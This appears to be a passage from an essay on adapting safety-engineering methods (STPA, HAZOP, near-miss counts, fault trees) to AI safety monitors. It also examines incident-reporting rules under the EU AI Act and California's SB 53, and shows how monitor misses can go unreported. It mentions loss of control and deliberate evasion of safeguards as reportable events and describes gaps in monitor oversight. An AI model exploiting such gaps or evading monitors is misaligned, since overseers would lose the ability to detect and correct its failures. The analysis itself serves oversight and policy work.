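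Some evidence suggests that such methods work on AI. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used STPA and two related methods to study how companies deploy advanced AI internally, and identified dangerous scenarios that current risk frameworks do not address. A language model generated the candidate scenarios for the STPA analysis. A list of such scenarios is a good source of test cases, but it can't show how often the scenarios occur or whether fixing them would reduce harm.

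Methods from physical systems need some adaptation for AI. HAZOP, an older method, has analysts consider each output of a system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding questions for AI, such as what would happen if the output were a lie or were biased or offensive.

Counting small violations before they become accidents also transfers well. In the safety case for a self-driving car, engineers may support the claim that the car won't hit pedestrians with a lesser claim that it stays at least a metre away from them. They can then count violations of the one-metre rule, which are far more common than collisions. An AI operator could likewise claim that every very long request gets a second check, then count the very long requests that don't get one. That count would reveal broken connections between a monitor and its surrounding software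 without anyone judging whether a request was dangerous.

Incident analysis transfers too, but AI developers have less practice at it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting reports doesn't by itself reduce risk, and says AI incident analysis is still at an early stage. It cites Mylius, who used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through the events that could have produced it. Causes inferred from a written report are hypotheses, and investigators still need logs or a replay to test them.

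### Who has to report a miss

These methods depend on someone learning that a miss occurred. Aviation has a strong system for this. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how airlines report accidents and incidents promptly, investigators examine them dispassionately, and the FAA can order a correction across a whole fleet. The NTSB investigates independently of manufacturers and regulators and publishes its findings. In the United States, carmakers must also report to NHTSA certain crashes involving automated driving.

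*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems in use, argues that this separation of roles is essential because without it, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It also cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to improve the European Union's AI reporting rules by separating reports from legal liability and setting up independent investigators.

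Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for certain incidents, including widespread breaches of laws that protect individuals. The provider then investigates its own system, though it must cooperate with the authorities. Before informing them, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Without this rule, a company might retrain its monitor the day after an incident and erase the version that failed, which investigators would need to replay the incident.

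If a classifier misses a dangerous message but the user comes to no harm, the provider has nothing to report, because the article defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to one of a list of harms. The provider must also have found at least a reasonable likelihood that its system was a cause, so if harm follows but nobody connects it to the conversation, the 15-day reporting period never starts. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks as one aim of the reporting duty, but reports required only after harm has occurred come too late to serve that aim well.

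The duty may also have little practical effect in late 2026. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August, but an amending law that took effect in July moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Bloomfield and Rushby mention a separate requirement that makers of general-purpose models posing "systemic risk" report serious incidents to the European Commission. This is more relevant to large language models, but it too covers serious incidents rather than misses themselves.

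California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists four kinds of event that these developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services: unauthorised tampering, a catastrophic risk that materialises, loss of control, and deliberate evasion of safeguards. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the deadline is 15 days after the developer discovers the incident, but only 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt.

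The threshold is very high. A California State Assembly analysis describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A missed threat before an attack on the scale of Tumbler Ridge, where eight people were killed, would probably not qualify. Nor would a self-harm classifier's failure in thousands of long conversations, unless it also met one of the four definitions.

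Even when SB 53 requires a report, researchers can learn little from it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the report must give the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of an advanced model. An investigator couldn't learn the monitor's input, score or threshold from these items. *SB 53* also exempts the reports from California's public records law, and McGuireWoods reports that the office will publish only anonymised, combined information, once a year from 2027. Members of the public can also submit reports, which could bring in cases that a developer hasn't noticed.

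Compulsory reporting in transport is also triggered mainly by harm, and it leaves out most near misses. The NTSB had to ask for a public database of close encounters after the Washington collision, and Ford learned of a fatal crash from an internet forum. But a crash leaves wreckage, and an independent agency can recover the recorders and publish the rule that stopped a monitor from raising an alert. Under the EU and California rules, the company running an AI monitor is usually the only party with evidence that the monitor missed something, and it has no duty to look for misses that nobody has linked to harm.
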